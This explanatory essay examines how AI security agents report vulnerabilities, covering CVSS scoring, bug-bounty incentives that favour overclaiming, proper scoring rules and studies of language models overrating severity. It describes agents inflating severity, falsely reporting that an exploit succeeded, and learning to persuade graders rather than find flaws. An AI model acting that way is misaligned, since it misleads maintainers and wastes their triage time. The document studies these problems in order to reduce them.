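# Training AI security agents to report severity and reproducibility honestly

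## What a vulnerability report claims and how it is checked

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to read or change other people's data, or to stop a service from working. Whoever finds one usually sends a private vulnerability report to the software's maintainers and gives them time, commonly 90 days, to release a fix before the details become public. The report typically includes a description of the flaw, the steps that trigger it and a statement of how much damage it could do.

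Automated tools have long been able to list suspicious places in code, but many of their alarms are false, and human experts had to sort them, prove which vulnerabilities were real and repair the code. AI agents now do much of this work too. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it open files, run commands, read the results and choose its next step. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri et al., 2026), a survey of the published evidence, found that by November 2026 such agents had discovered, proved and patched vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention. In discovery and proof, the best systems' results held up roughly nine times in ten, about as often as a human expert's. These systems included some built on open-weight models, which anyone can download.

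A maintainer cannot tell from a report's prose whether one of the best systems wrote it, because weak agents also write fluent reports. Someone therefore has to check the claims.

### From suspicion to accepted report

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the fairly simple set-up Anthropic uses to test its Claude models for this kind of work. The researchers put the target program and its source code into a container, a sealed-off environment with no internet connection, and ask the model in about a paragraph to find a security vulnerability. The agent reads the code, guesses at a flaw, runs the program to confirm or reject the guess, and repeats. It finishes by either stating that it found no bug or writing a bug report with reproduction steps and a proof of concept, an input or procedure that triggers the flaw. To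 spread the search, the model first rates every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to hold an interesting bug, and separate agents start with the highest-rated files. At the end, a fresh agent reads each report and judges whether the bug is "real and interesting", which removes bugs that are technically valid but matter to almost nobody.

Larger operations divide the work further. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company, which runs internet infrastructure, used the same model to search more than fifty of its own code repositories. About fifty agents work at once, each looking for one class of attack in one part of the code. A different agent, which cannot add findings of its own, then tries to disprove each result. Another checks whether input from outside the system can reach the flaw.

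Suppose an open-source web service called Crumbsheet turns recipes uploaded by visitors into printable pages. An agent reads the file that scales the ingredients and notices that the code divides every amount by the number of servings. Nothing in that file prevents the number from being zero. At this point the agent has only a suspected bug, because code elsewhere might check for zero.

The agent starts its own copy of Crumbsheet and uploads a recipe for zero servings. The process that handles the upload stops with an error. The agent restarts everything from a clean state and uploads the same file, and the error recurs, which makes the file a proof of concept. Next the agent checks who could send such a recipe and finds that the upload page needs no account. It then checks the damage and finds that other visitors see at most a short delay, because Crumbsheet runs several processes side by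 side and the stopped one restarts within a second. No data leaks and no stored recipe changes.

In an accurate report, the agent would write that a recipe with zero servings stops one process in the current release, that anyone who can open the upload page can cause this, that the process restarts by itself, and that the agent saw no effect on data. It would add that it tried only the default settings. The maintainer then begins triage, which means deciding whether the report is real, whether it is a security matter and how urgent it is. She uploads the attached recipe to her own copy, sees the process stop, reads the few lines of code involved and agrees that a stranger could reach them. She rates the severity Medium, adds a check for zero and a test, publishes a new release and closes the report as accepted.

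After the same afternoon's work, the agent could have reported that a remote attacker can take over the server and that the flaw is Critical. The crash would still be real, but the other two claims would be overclaiming, which means stating more certainty, severity or exploitability than the evidence supports, intentionally or not. The maintainer would confirm the crash in ten minutes and might spend the rest of the day looking for a way to take over the server.

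### Five claims that can come apart

A report like the one on Crumbsheet makes five claims: the flaw exists, someone else can reproduce it, an attacker can reach it, it causes a given harm, and the finder has the stated level of confidence. Each claim can be true while the next is false, but readers tend to treat them as a single claim because evidence for one makes the others seem more likely.

A flaw may exist even if nobody can reproduce it. The standard document on severity scoring, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*, gives the example of a program that crashes occasionally, with signs of memory corruption, but never on demand. (FIRST is a US non-profit that supports security incident response teams.) A report of such a crash may be entirely correct and still give the maintainer little to work with.

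A flaw may also be perfectly reproducible but impossible for an attacker to reach. An agent can write a small test that passes an internal function a value no visitor could send, and the function will fail every time. Carlini and colleagues describe a bug that was introduced in 2003 into FFmpeg, a widely used library for video files, and became a vulnerability only in 2010, when somebody reorganised the code around it. A 2005 report that called it a vulnerability would have been wrong, even though its description of the code was correct. Cloudflare calls tracing reachability the most important stage of its pipeline. Its engineers also found that the model answers better when asked separately whether the code is buggy and whether an attacker can reach the bug from outside.

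An attacker who can reach a flaw may still gain nothing from it. According to Stephen Sims, who teaches at the security training company SANS, a crash can be a way to keep a service offline, a first step towards running the attacker's own code, or a reliability problem that nobody can exploit (Sims, in *AI Can Find Bugs, But Human Knowledge Still Proves Them*). An older security policy of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, excludes small memory leaks from what counts as a vulnerability, even though a leak is a real defect. In a note on a benchmark for exploit writing, Anthropic says that a proof of concept indicates that a bug is reproducible or reachable but does not establish whether anyone could do damage with it.

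Sims therefore wants testers to distinguish leads, which are worth investigating, from validated findings. Before testers report a lead, he wants them to state the behaviour and where it occurred, what the attacker must control, which security boundary the attack crosses, the exact steps, and the demonstrated impact rather than the theoretical worst case.

The effect that a tester demonstrates can be much milder than what the flaw allows, though. A tester who wants to show that an attacker can run commands on a server will often choose a harmless one, such as a command that makes the server wait ten seconds. A report that mentioned only the delay would understate the flaw. For this reason, *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) proposes a report form with separate fields for the capability that the attacker obtains, the effect that the proof of concept showed, and the further consequences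 that the reporter claims. An assessor would score severity from only the first two, and the claimed consequences would stay in the form as a quotation. This seems about right for Crumbsheet too, where the capability is "stop one process for a second" and a takeover would appear only among the claims.

The last claim in a report is how certain the finder is. Cloudflare's engineers write that a good human researcher states how sure they are, while model-written findings mostly lack this and instead contain words like "possibly" and "could in theory". These hedged findings vastly outnumber the solid ones, so a hedge carries almost no information.

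Precision and calibration are both useful here, but they are easy to confuse. Precision is the share of reported findings that are real. Lbath and colleagues use it to grade agents because people can check every finding an agent reports, but nobody knows how many vulnerabilities it missed. An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its claims are true, so about 80% of the findings it calls 80% likely should be real.

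Imagine three agents that each report 100 findings, of which 60 are real. All three have a precision of 60%.

- One agent gives every finding a confidence of 95%. It is badly calibrated, since only 60 in 100 hold up.
- Another gives every finding 60%. Its calibration is perfect and of little practical use, because the maintainer still has no idea where to start.
- The last gives 60 findings a confidence of 90%, and 54 of them are real. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 15%, and 6 of them are real. This agent is also perfectly calibrated, and a maintainer with one free afternoon knows which reports to open.

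Recipients therefore want good calibration, but the agent's confidence also has to vary with the evidence. Ideally, the agent states its confidence in each claim separately, since it can be certain about a crash and quite unsure whether outsiders can cause it.

### How severity becomes a number

Most reports state severity as a word (Low, Medium, High or Critical), and often also as a score from 0 to 10. Both usually come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST maintains. In version 3.1, an assessor makes eight judgments, which together form the CVSS vector, and a fixed formula turns them into the base score.

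| Metric | What the assessor decides | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | How close the attacker must be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity | Whether success depends on conditions that the attacker does not control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
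| User Interaction | Whether another person must do something first | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the harm crosses into a part of the system under a different security authority | Unchanged or Changed (selects the formula) |
| Confidentiality | How much protected information the attacker gets | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Integrity | How far the attacker can alter data | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
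| Availability | How far the attacker can shut the component down | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

Several of these words have narrower meanings than in ordinary speech. "Adjacent" means that the attacker must be, for example, on the same local network or within Bluetooth range. "Local" covers an attacker who already has access to the machine, and also one who gets a user to open a malicious document, even if the document came by e-mail. "Scope" changes when, for instance, a flaw in a sandboxed program lets an attacker affect the system outside the sandbox. It doesn't measure how extensive the damage is. When scope changes, the weights for low and high privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.5, and a steeper formula applies.

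With scope unchanged, the calculation in the specification runs as follows:

```
ISS            = 1 − (1 − Confidentiality) × (1 − Integrity) × (1 − Availability)
Impact         = 6.42 × ISS
Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity
                      × Privileges Required × User Interaction
Base score     = Impact + Exploitability, at most 10, rounded up to one decimal
```

ISS stands for the impact sub-score. If the impact is zero, the base score is zero too, however easy the attack.

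One example is a flaw that an attacker can exploit over the network, with low complexity, no privileges and no help from a user, and that has High impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Its ISS is 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44, or 0.915, which makes the impact 5.87. Its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. If only the attack vector changes, from Network to Local, the impact stays the same, exploitability falls to 2.52, and the sum of 8.39 rounds up to 8.4.

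The specification sorts scores into bands: Low runs from 0.1 to 3.9, Medium from 4.0 to 6.9, High from 7.0 to 8.9 and Critical from 9.0 to 10.0. The network version of the flaw is thus Critical and the local version High, on the strength of a single judgment about where the attacker sits. (A newer version 4.0 of CVSS exists, and NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, lists the same bands for it.)

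For Crumbsheet, the first five judgments match those of the 9.8 flaw, because anyone on the internet can upload a recipe. Only the impact differs. Confidentiality and integrity are None, and availability is Low because one process restarts while the others keep running. That gives a score of 5.3, a Medium. If the recipe had taken down the whole service for as long as the attacker kept sending it, availability would be High and the score would be 7.5, a High. The report that claims a takeover gives a score of 9.8. The formula is mechanical, so a wrong score always comes from a wrong vector or bad arithmetic, as Feng and colleagues note. In their experiments, language models often got the vector wrong, mostly by overstating severity.

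FIRST gives assessors rules against this. They should count only what the attacker gains through the flaw, so if an attacker could already read the files and can now also write to them, only the impact on integrity counts. They should also limit the impact to a reasonable final outcome that they are confident an attacker can achieve. But other rules raise the score. Assessors must assume that the attacker already knows about the flaw and that the software has whatever configuration the attack needs. A flaw can therefore correctly be scored Critical even if it depends on a setting that hardly anyone switches on. *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, a guide from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), stresses that CVSS measures severity and should not be the only tool for judging risk.

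The decimals in a CVSS score don't mean much. FIRST's working group sorted real vulnerabilities into severity groups by judgment, then worked with the consultancy Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until its scores roughly matched those groups. It accepted scores up to half a point outside the intended range.

CVSS also has an optional metric for confidence, called Report Confidence. It multiplies the base score by 1 if the flaw is confirmed, 0.96 if confidence is reasonable and 0.92 if the cause is unknown. Another optional metric, Exploit Code Maturity, has a lowest multiplier of 0.91, for purely theoretical exploits. Applying the lowest value of both to the 9.8 flaw gives 8.3, which is still well inside the High range. FIRST adds that it is doubtful whether a base score applies at all in such uncertain cases. Most organisations publish only the base score, so readers can't use it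 to tell a guess from a proven attack with the same vector.

### Who pays for a report, and who pays for a wrong one

Severity also affects how much a researcher is paid. In a bug bounty program, a company or project pays outside researchers for reporting vulnerabilities, often through a platform such as HackerOne or Huntr that passes the reports on. The reward typically grows with severity, as Feng and colleagues note, so a report rated Critical instead of Medium usually earns more as well as moving up the queue. On Huntr, the vendor and the researcher agree on the CVSS vector during triage, and the platform publishes it with the report. The published severity is therefore negotiated, and the researcher usually earns more if it is higher. Not all projects offer bounties, and curl has ended its program.

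CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities between finders and vendors, makes validation and prioritisation the next steps after a report arrives. In its guide for vendors, it warns that some people may send reports to waste the recipient's time, and that others sincerely believe a flaw is much more serious than it is. CERT/CC considers it reasonable to decline either kind of report, as long as the vendor explains its analysis and lets the reporter appeal.

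Comparing an AI agent's report with the record of its run can distinguish a mistake from dishonesty. Suppose the agent saw Crumbsheet stop, misread the error message as a sign of corrupted memory, and reported that a takeover was possible. That report is mistaken. Now suppose the agent never attempted a takeover but reported that it had worked in ten tries out of ten. It is fair to call that report dishonest because it contradicts what the agent's own run showed, regardless of whether one thinks language models have intentions.

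The maintainer usually has only the report. A claimed takeover reads the same to her whether the claim is true or false, so she has to do the same work: set up the right version, follow the steps, read the code, look for a path that the report may have described badly, and write an answer. Cloudflare's engineers make the same point about speculative findings, each of which takes human attention to dismiss, and this adds up over thousands of them. If checking any report takes two hours, the time spent per real finding is two hours divided by the precision (the share of reports that are real), which is about two and a quarter hours at 90% precision and twenty hours at 10%. Inflated severity also misdirects attention when the flaw is real, because a Medium labeled Critical gets checked before a genuine High.

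The difference between error and dishonesty matters more to the agent's developers. Better tools and a second look at the evidence can correct an agent that misread a crash, but they will help much less with one that has learned to report takeovers because those reports are rewarded more.

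## Theory: why bounty-style rewards favour overclaiming

A typical bounty program pays for a valid report and charges nothing for an invalid one. Suppose a finder thinks a suspected flaw has a 5% chance of being real. Sending the report earns 5% of a bounty on average and keeping quiet earns nothing, so the finder should send it. The same is true at 1%. The only deterrent is the effort of writing the report, which language models have made very small.

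Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, turned this argument into an economic model. Finders in the model divide their time between searching for flaws and checking what they found. They discard whatever they have checked and found false, and they send in everything else, including the findings they never checked. A finder's payoff is:

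```
payoff = b × Φ × D(t) − W × (t + v)
```

Here t is the time spent searching and v the time spent checking. D(t) is the number of suspected flaws the search finds, Φ is the share of them that are real, b is the bounty, and W is the value of the finder's time. Checking only lowers the finder's payoff. It removes false reports, which earn nothing, and it adds no true ones, because the finder would have sent those unchecked. The finder therefore does best by not checking at all, whatever the bounty. A higher bounty only makes finders search longer and send more reports, both true and false. AI tools make checking faster, but in this model any time the finder spends on it is still wasted.

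Programs also commonly pay only the first person to report a given flaw. *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) attributes poor reports to this rule, since hackers sometimes race to submit. A finder who spends an afternoon checking a flaw loses that time and also risks losing the bounty to someone who reports it first.

Laszka and colleagues cite early figures from two bounty platforms that fit the model. Bugcrowd's public programs marked 34.5% of submissions invalid between January 2013 and June 2015. On HackerOne, the share was 54% before the platform took measures to reduce invalid submissions. "Invalid" here covers spam, reports of flaws that don't exist or have no security impact, and reports on software outside the program's scope. Inexperienced reporters would presumably send some of these under any payment rule.

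Severity works in much the same way. Unless the program punishes exaggeration, a finder never earns less by claiming a higher rating. Suppose a finder reports a Medium flaw as Critical. If the reviewer corrects the rating, the finder still gets the Medium bounty, which is all an honest report would have earned. If the reviewer accepts the claim or settles on High, the finder gets more.

How often overclaiming pays more than honest reporting depends on who sets the reward. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's program, where the company's own reviewers judge severity and decide the payment. They can pay less for a poor report or for a flaw that is hard to exploit, so an inflated claim raises the payment only if it persuades them. The study also found that finders respond to money. After Google roughly tripled its top rewards in July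 2024, it received more high-value bugs from both veterans and newcomers. The data cover only vulnerabilities that Google confirmed, so they can't show whether exaggerated claims also became more common.

Bounty incentives can influence an AI agent through its operator and developer, even though the agent has no use for the money. The operator collects the bounty and decides which reports to send. The developer may train the agent with a reward structured like a bounty. Training reinforces whatever behaviour scored well, so the agent can learn to overclaim without any motive of its own.

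### When silence scores better than a guess

Tests of language models often have the same payoffs as a bounty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares the models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess can gain a point but can't lose one, so a student who wants the best score never leaves a blank. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines are graded this way, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair real software.

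They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and grading accordingly. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t). A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect:

```
expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)
```

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so answering raises the expected score only above the threshold. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2.) A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, and should say it doesn't know. The table gives the expected score of an answer at three levels of confidence.

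| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | 60% sure | 75% sure | 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.5 | 0 |

A bounty program that charges nothing for invalid reports corresponds to the top row, where answering always pays.

The same researchers later tried these rules on four models from late 2025. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), they put 4,326 short factual questions to each model, with and without a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The safeguard lowered all four models' scores on plain accuracy, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro falling from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have discarded it. When wrong answers lost one point each,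 the safeguard raised all four scores, and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

The experiment also showed that stating a penalty isn't enough to make models judge their own answers well. When the question included a penalty of 3 or 9 and the models had no safeguard, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but they still overestimated how often they were right.

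A threshold also gives the maintainer little information. Under the 75% rule, a finder who is 76% sure and one who is 99% sure both send a report, and the maintainer can't tell which to open first. She would rather know how confident each finder is. That requires what statisticians call a proper scoring rule, under which a finder earns the highest expected score by stating their true confidence.

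The best-known example comes from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. As a reward it reads:

```
reward = 1 − (q − y)²
```

Here q is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose an agent's finding has a 0.6 probability of being real. If the agent states 0.6, it earns 0.84 when the finding is real and 0.64 when it isn't, which averages 0.76. If it states 0.95, it earns almost 1 when the finding is real but less than 0.1 when it isn't, and the average drops to about 0.64.

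In general, if the true probability is p and the agent states q, the average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)². The agent's statement affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p and grows with the square of the gap. Understating therefore lowers the average reward as much as overstating by the same amount.

The Brier reward has gaps too. An agent that correctly gives a false claim a probability of 0 earns the full reward of 1, the same as one that correctly gives a Critical flaw a probability of 1. The rule therefore rewards honesty about a claim already being assessed, but it doesn't encourage agents to look for difficult flaws. It also scores one yes-or-no claim at a time, so an agent could earn a high score for "the program crashes" while inflating a takeover claim that nobody scores.

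### What a report can signal

Maintainers could tolerate bad incentives if good and bad reports looked different. The economist Michael Spence worked out when good and bad candidates can be told apart in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his example, employers can't see how productive an applicant is, but they can see education. Some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. An amount y of education costs the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones y/2.

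Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. Getting 1.5 units costs the more productive applicants 0.75 and the others 1.5. The more productive applicants get the education, because 2 − 0.75 is more than 1, and the others don't, because 2 − 1.5 is less than 1. Education therefore separates the two groups, even though nobody learns anything from it in this example. If it cost both groups 0.75, everyone would get it and employers couldn't use it to tell them apart. A signal is informative only if it costs less for those who have the quality in question.

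Fluent technical detail used to be a reasonable signal that a vulnerability report accurately described a real flaw, because somebody who understood the flaw could write that detail fairly quickly and somebody who didn't would struggle. With a language model, both can produce it with almost equally little effort. The word "Critical" never met Spence's condition, because typing it takes the same effort whatever the flaw does.

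A working proof of concept comes much closer. It is fairly easy to produce for a flaw that exists and usually very hard for one that doesn't. But it is evidence only for what it demonstrates. An agent could attach the Crumbsheet recipe to a false claim of a takeover, so honest and inflated reports of a real flaw can contain identical evidence.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) predicts that as suspected flaws become cheaper to find, reports of mere suspicion will lose value and bounty programs will increasingly pay for how well a finder has documented and validated a flaw. That would shift payment towards evidence that is still hard to fake.

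Katie Moussouris, who was among the first to run large bug bounties, for Microsoft and then the Pentagon, puts much of the blame on the platforms. She was already dismayed by how companies used bounties in the podcast episode *Katie Moussouris on Bug Bounties* (Wittes, Moussouris and Patja, 2024). When curl ended its bounty in January 2026, she wrote that platforms had created a perverse incentive by rewarding "spray & pray" and that AI had accelerated it. Her talk later that year, *The Tyranny of Optimization and the Stability of Automated Governments* (Moussouris, 2026), describes programs flooded with already known vulnerabilities and with invented ones that inexperienced users submit as real. She considers open-source projects especially exposed because they often can't afford to pay for triage.

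### Reputation as a penalty

Platforms do charge for bad reports, though mostly in points. HackerOne starts every reporter with 100 points and adjusts the total when a program closes a report. HackerOne's *Reputation* page lists the main values:

| Outcome | Points |
|---|---|
| Triaged or Resolved, meaning that the program accepts the report | +7 |
| Informative, meaning that it acknowledges the report but pays no bounty | 0 |
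| Not Applicable | −5 |
| Spam | −10 |
| A bounty, depending on its size compared with the program's average | +10 to +50 |

Reporters with many points can get invitations to private programs, and the platform limits how many reports those with few points can send. The points therefore act as the kind of penalty Kalai and colleagues recommend, and the published point values imply a threshold.

If a report will end up either accepted without a bounty or marked Not Applicable, sending it gains points on average when the chance of acceptance is above 5/12, or 42%. The threshold falls to 23% with the smallest bounty, when acceptance brings 17 points, and to 8% with the largest, when it brings 57. If the worst likely outcome is Informative, there is no threshold. The penalty therefore deters least when the finder hopes for the largest bounty. HackerOne also lists no deduction for a severity rating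 that the program later lowers.

A reporter can raise a points total by submitting more reports. HackerOne acknowledged this problem in *Expanding Reputation*, where it introduced a second score called Signal. Signal is the average number of points per report, excluding points for bounties, and ranges from −10 to 7. According to HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* page, Signal leaves out duplicates, reports the reporter withdrew and reports closed as Informative.

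Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, requires established reporters to have a Signal of at least 1.0 and lets newcomers send a limited number of reports. A reporter whose counted reports were all either accepted or Not Applicable needs half of them accepted to reach 1.0. But a reporter with ten accepted reports, ten Not Applicable and two hundred Informative also has a Signal of exactly 1.0, although fewer than 5% of those reports described valid vulnerabilities.

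The exemption has a sensible purpose, since a researcher who finds a genuine defect and honestly misjudges its security impact shouldn't lose points. HackerOne explained in *Reputation, Signal & Impact Calculation Enhancements* that one aim of its changes was to give reporters "peace of mind" about bugs that end up as Informative. But the exemption also protects someone who knowingly presents an ordinary bug as a vulnerability. Programs can also choose the harsher label, Not Applicable. GitHub uses it for reports in its listed ineligible categories and warns that this may lower the reporter's Signal.

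HackerOne's measures appear to have helped, judging by its own figures. *Introducing Reputation* put the average share of valid reports at 19%, with some programs as low as 6%. By March 2016, the share of reports closed as Not Applicable or Spam had fallen by about half, to 28%, according to *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements*. Several changes happened over the same period, so these figures can't isolate the effect of reputation scores. They also predate language models that write convincing reports.

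Laszka and colleagues compared three kinds of policy in their model: a minimum accuracy for finders, a cap on reports, and a deduction for each invalid report. When finders differed in how well they could check their work, the best minimum accuracy raised the organisation's net benefit by 31%, the best cap by 13%, and the best deduction by 52%. The deduction did best because each finder could choose how much checking was worthwhile, while a minimum accuracy applied equally to all of them. The researchers chose the model's inputs, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages. None of the policies helped at low bounties, because finders had too little reason to take part.

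### When penalties and verdicts go wrong

All these rules score a report against somebody's verdict, and the verdict can be wrong. Suppose a finder is 80% sure that a flaw is real, and reviewers reject one real flaw in five but never accept a false one. The chance of acceptance is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Under the 75% rule, the finder does better on average by staying silent, even though 80% clears the threshold. Under the Brier reward, the finder scores best on average by stating 64%, because the reward depends on whether reviewers accept the flaw, not on whether it is real.

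Reviewers who accept false claims cause the opposite problem, because they reward whatever persuades them. Kalai and colleagues note that some benchmarks use language models as graders, and that these graders may occasionally mark a confident wrong answer as right. An agent trained on these grades could get better at convincing the grader but not at finding flaws.

*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) describes a real case in which triagers wrongly rejected reports of leaked private keys from the security company GitGuardian. They closed the reports as Informative because they wanted proof of exploitation, which would have required an actual attack. When programs require proof, triagers can therefore end up rejecting true reports because producing the proof would do harm.

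Even when every verdict is correct, a penalty for false reports keeps some real flaws from being reported. Under the 75% rule, a finder with a hundred suspected flaws, each 60% likely to be real, should report none, so about 60 real flaws go unreported. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed flaw does compared with a wasted check. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalty to the real harm, which varies with the problem and the people affected.

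In a model by Oyama and colleagues, deposits, proof requirements and limits on reports make participation more burdensome for honest researchers but don't affect attackers, who never use the platform. In their main example, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9, so attackers find severe flaws first more often. The vendor spends less on triage. If its bounty stays fixed, it is worse off overall when its triage burden is light and better off when the burden is heavy.

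The researchers who remain also succeed more often, because they have fewer rivals. A platform that tracked only success per researcher would conclude that its rules were working. However, the model contains no low-quality reports, so it leaves out the main benefit the rules are meant to bring. It is good evidence that deterrence has drawbacks, but it can't show whether the benefits outweigh them.

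Some platforms try to charge testers only for careless reports. Laszka and colleagues mention an early proposal to make testers pay the cost of processing their reports, but they thought it would deter too many people to be practical. Cantina, a bounty platform, now takes a deposit with each submission. Oyama and colleagues write that the platform keeps the deposit for spam and low-effort AI reports and refunds it when it rejects a report made in good faith. This protects testers who make honest mistakes, if reviewers can tell those mistakes from careless ones.

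Severity is harder to score than whether a flaw exists, because vendors and researchers partly negotiate it, as they do on Huntr. Sophos, a security company with its own bounty program, calls disagreements over reproducibility, severity and scope "part of the territory" and gives them as one reason for using an outside platform. If a researcher claims Critical for a flaw that deserves Medium and negotiates a rating of High, the claim has inflated the rating that would later be used to judge its accuracy. An honest claim of Medium would count as an underestimate against that rating.

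## Experiments on how language models rate severity

Language models tend to overrate severity even when they gain nothing from a high rating. The most detailed evidence comes from *Narratives Mislead*, in which Feng and colleagues asked eight models to score bug bounty reports written by other people. Most of the models' errors were overestimates.

The researchers collected 4,281 public reports from Huntr and HackerOne and set aside 240 of the Huntr reports for testing. They treated the CVSS vector agreed on by the vendor and finder as the right answer for each test report. Of these reports, 43 are Critical, 77 High, 94 Medium and 25 Low, and one has no severity. The models read each report in full, including the steps, the proof of concept and the finder's account of the impact.

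The models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, DeepSeek-R1, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. Four of them are small enough for a vendor to run itself, which matters because vendors are reluctant to send reports of unpatched flaws to an outside service. The researchers tried four prompts:

- a plain request for a score
- a request to work in steps, by identifying the flaw and its impact, judging each of the eight metrics and then computing the score
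- the plain request with one annotated example report
- the steps and the example together

DeepSeek-R1 reasons in steps anyway, so it received only the two prompts without them. That left 30 combinations of model and prompt.

The best combinations chose the right severity level for 49.58% of the reports. Always answering Medium would have been right for 39.17%, and an older method that only counts words and short phrases was right for 42.92%. With 240 reports, an accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about six points either way, so the best models were barely ahead of word counting.

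The researchers also fine-tuned the four small models, training them further on the other 4,041 scored reports. The best result was 56.25%, which they call optimistic because they chose the training settings using the same 240 reports.

The table shows how the errors varied across the 30 combinations.

| Share of reports | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Scored too high | 45.4% | 91.0% |
| Scored too low | 7.2% | 47.9% |
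| Wrong by two or more severity levels | 5.0% | 41.6% |

Overrating was much more common than underrating overall, but the gap varied. The combination that scored 47.9% of reports too low must have scored between 45.4% and 52.1% of them too high, so its errors were close to balanced.

When the prompt included an example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 Low reports, and none rated more than ten reports Low in total. Most models rated too many reports High, and one rated 123 High when only 77 were. A maintainer using these ratings would find the least urgent reports mixed in with the urgent ones.

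A few errors were purely arithmetic. DeepSeek-R1 and the larger Llama both produced a vector that scores 10.0 but reported the score as 9.8. These errors disappear if the model supplies only the vector and an ordinary program computes the score.

### Three ways of misreading a report

To find out why the models overrated severity, Feng and colleagues took four reports and compared the models' reasons for each metric with the agreed vector. They found three recurring errors.

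Models often rate possible harm as if it had been demonstrated. One report described a path traversal, a flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. The finder reported that an attacker could overwrite files, for instance to plant login keys. The agreed vector rates confidentiality None, because the flaw itself discloses no data. Every model that gave a usable answer rated confidentiality High. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was that overwriting files lets an attacker run code, which exposes data. For a network flaw that needs no login or user action and has only a High integrity impact, changing confidentiality from None to High raises the score from 7.5 to 9.1.

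This reasoning has some basis, since an attacker who can overwrite any file can often go on to run code. But under FIRST's rules, assessors count only outcomes they are confident of, and the report described code execution only as a possibility.

The models also treated severe harm as a change of scope, although scope depends on security authority, not the extent of the damage. The researchers tested this with an example from the CVSS specification, in which a flaw in Microsoft Word lets an attacker compromise all of a computer's system files. The specification rates the scope Unchanged because Word and those files are under the same authority. All eight models answered Changed. A newer model answered correctly, but it may have memorized the example. For Crumbsheet, the recipe service from the first section, this mistake alone would raise the score from 5.3 to 5.8.

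Models tended to give higher severity ratings when information was missing. The output of several models described a report as incomplete and then rated it higher, and GPT-4o's output described its approach as cautious. This is consistent with the results for different kinds of flaw. The median accuracy across the prompted and fine-tuned models was 62.5% for access control flaws but only 28.6% for flaws that let users upload dangerous files. The severity of an unrestricted upload depends on what the server does with the file, and reports rarely include this information.

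Missing information also makes Low reports particularly hard to recognise. Feng and colleagues point out that a low score is a claim that no worse attack exists. One plausible attack is enough to justify a high score. Crumbsheet's 5.3 depends on the agent having checked that no data leaked, no recipe changed and the other processes kept running. If the agent had reported only that the server crashed, a reader would have little reason to choose 5.3 over 7.5. An agent that reports a modest severity therefore needs to list what it looked for and didn't find.

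There is less evidence for these explanations than for the overrating. The explanations are based on four reports, and the researchers did not count how often each error occurred across all 240.

### A report form that keeps claims apart from evidence

Feng and colleagues designed the report form from the first section to prevent these three errors. The table lists all eight fields, and its right-hand column shows how an agent might fill them in for Crumbsheet if it also recorded the inflated takeover claim.

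| Field | Purpose | Crumbsheet |
|---|---|---|
| Affected component and the authority it runs under | Settles scope | The ingredient scaler, running as part of the web service |
| Entry point, and who controls the input | Settles how close the attacker must be and what access they need | The upload page, which is open to any visitor |
| Preconditions | Settles complexity, access and user interaction | Default settings, no account, no action by anyone else |
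| Capability the attacker obtains | Main basis for impact | Stop one process for up to a second |
| Effect that the proof of concept showed | Supports the impact rating | The process stopped and restarted |
| Consequences the reporter claims, quoted | Kept but not scored | "A remote attacker can take over the server" |
| Facts the report does not establish, metric by metric | Stops the assessor from silently assuming the worst | Whether many uploads at once would stop every process |
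| Summary of the evidence, without exploit code | Lets someone assess the flaw without receiving an attack | A recipe for zero servings causes an error each time |

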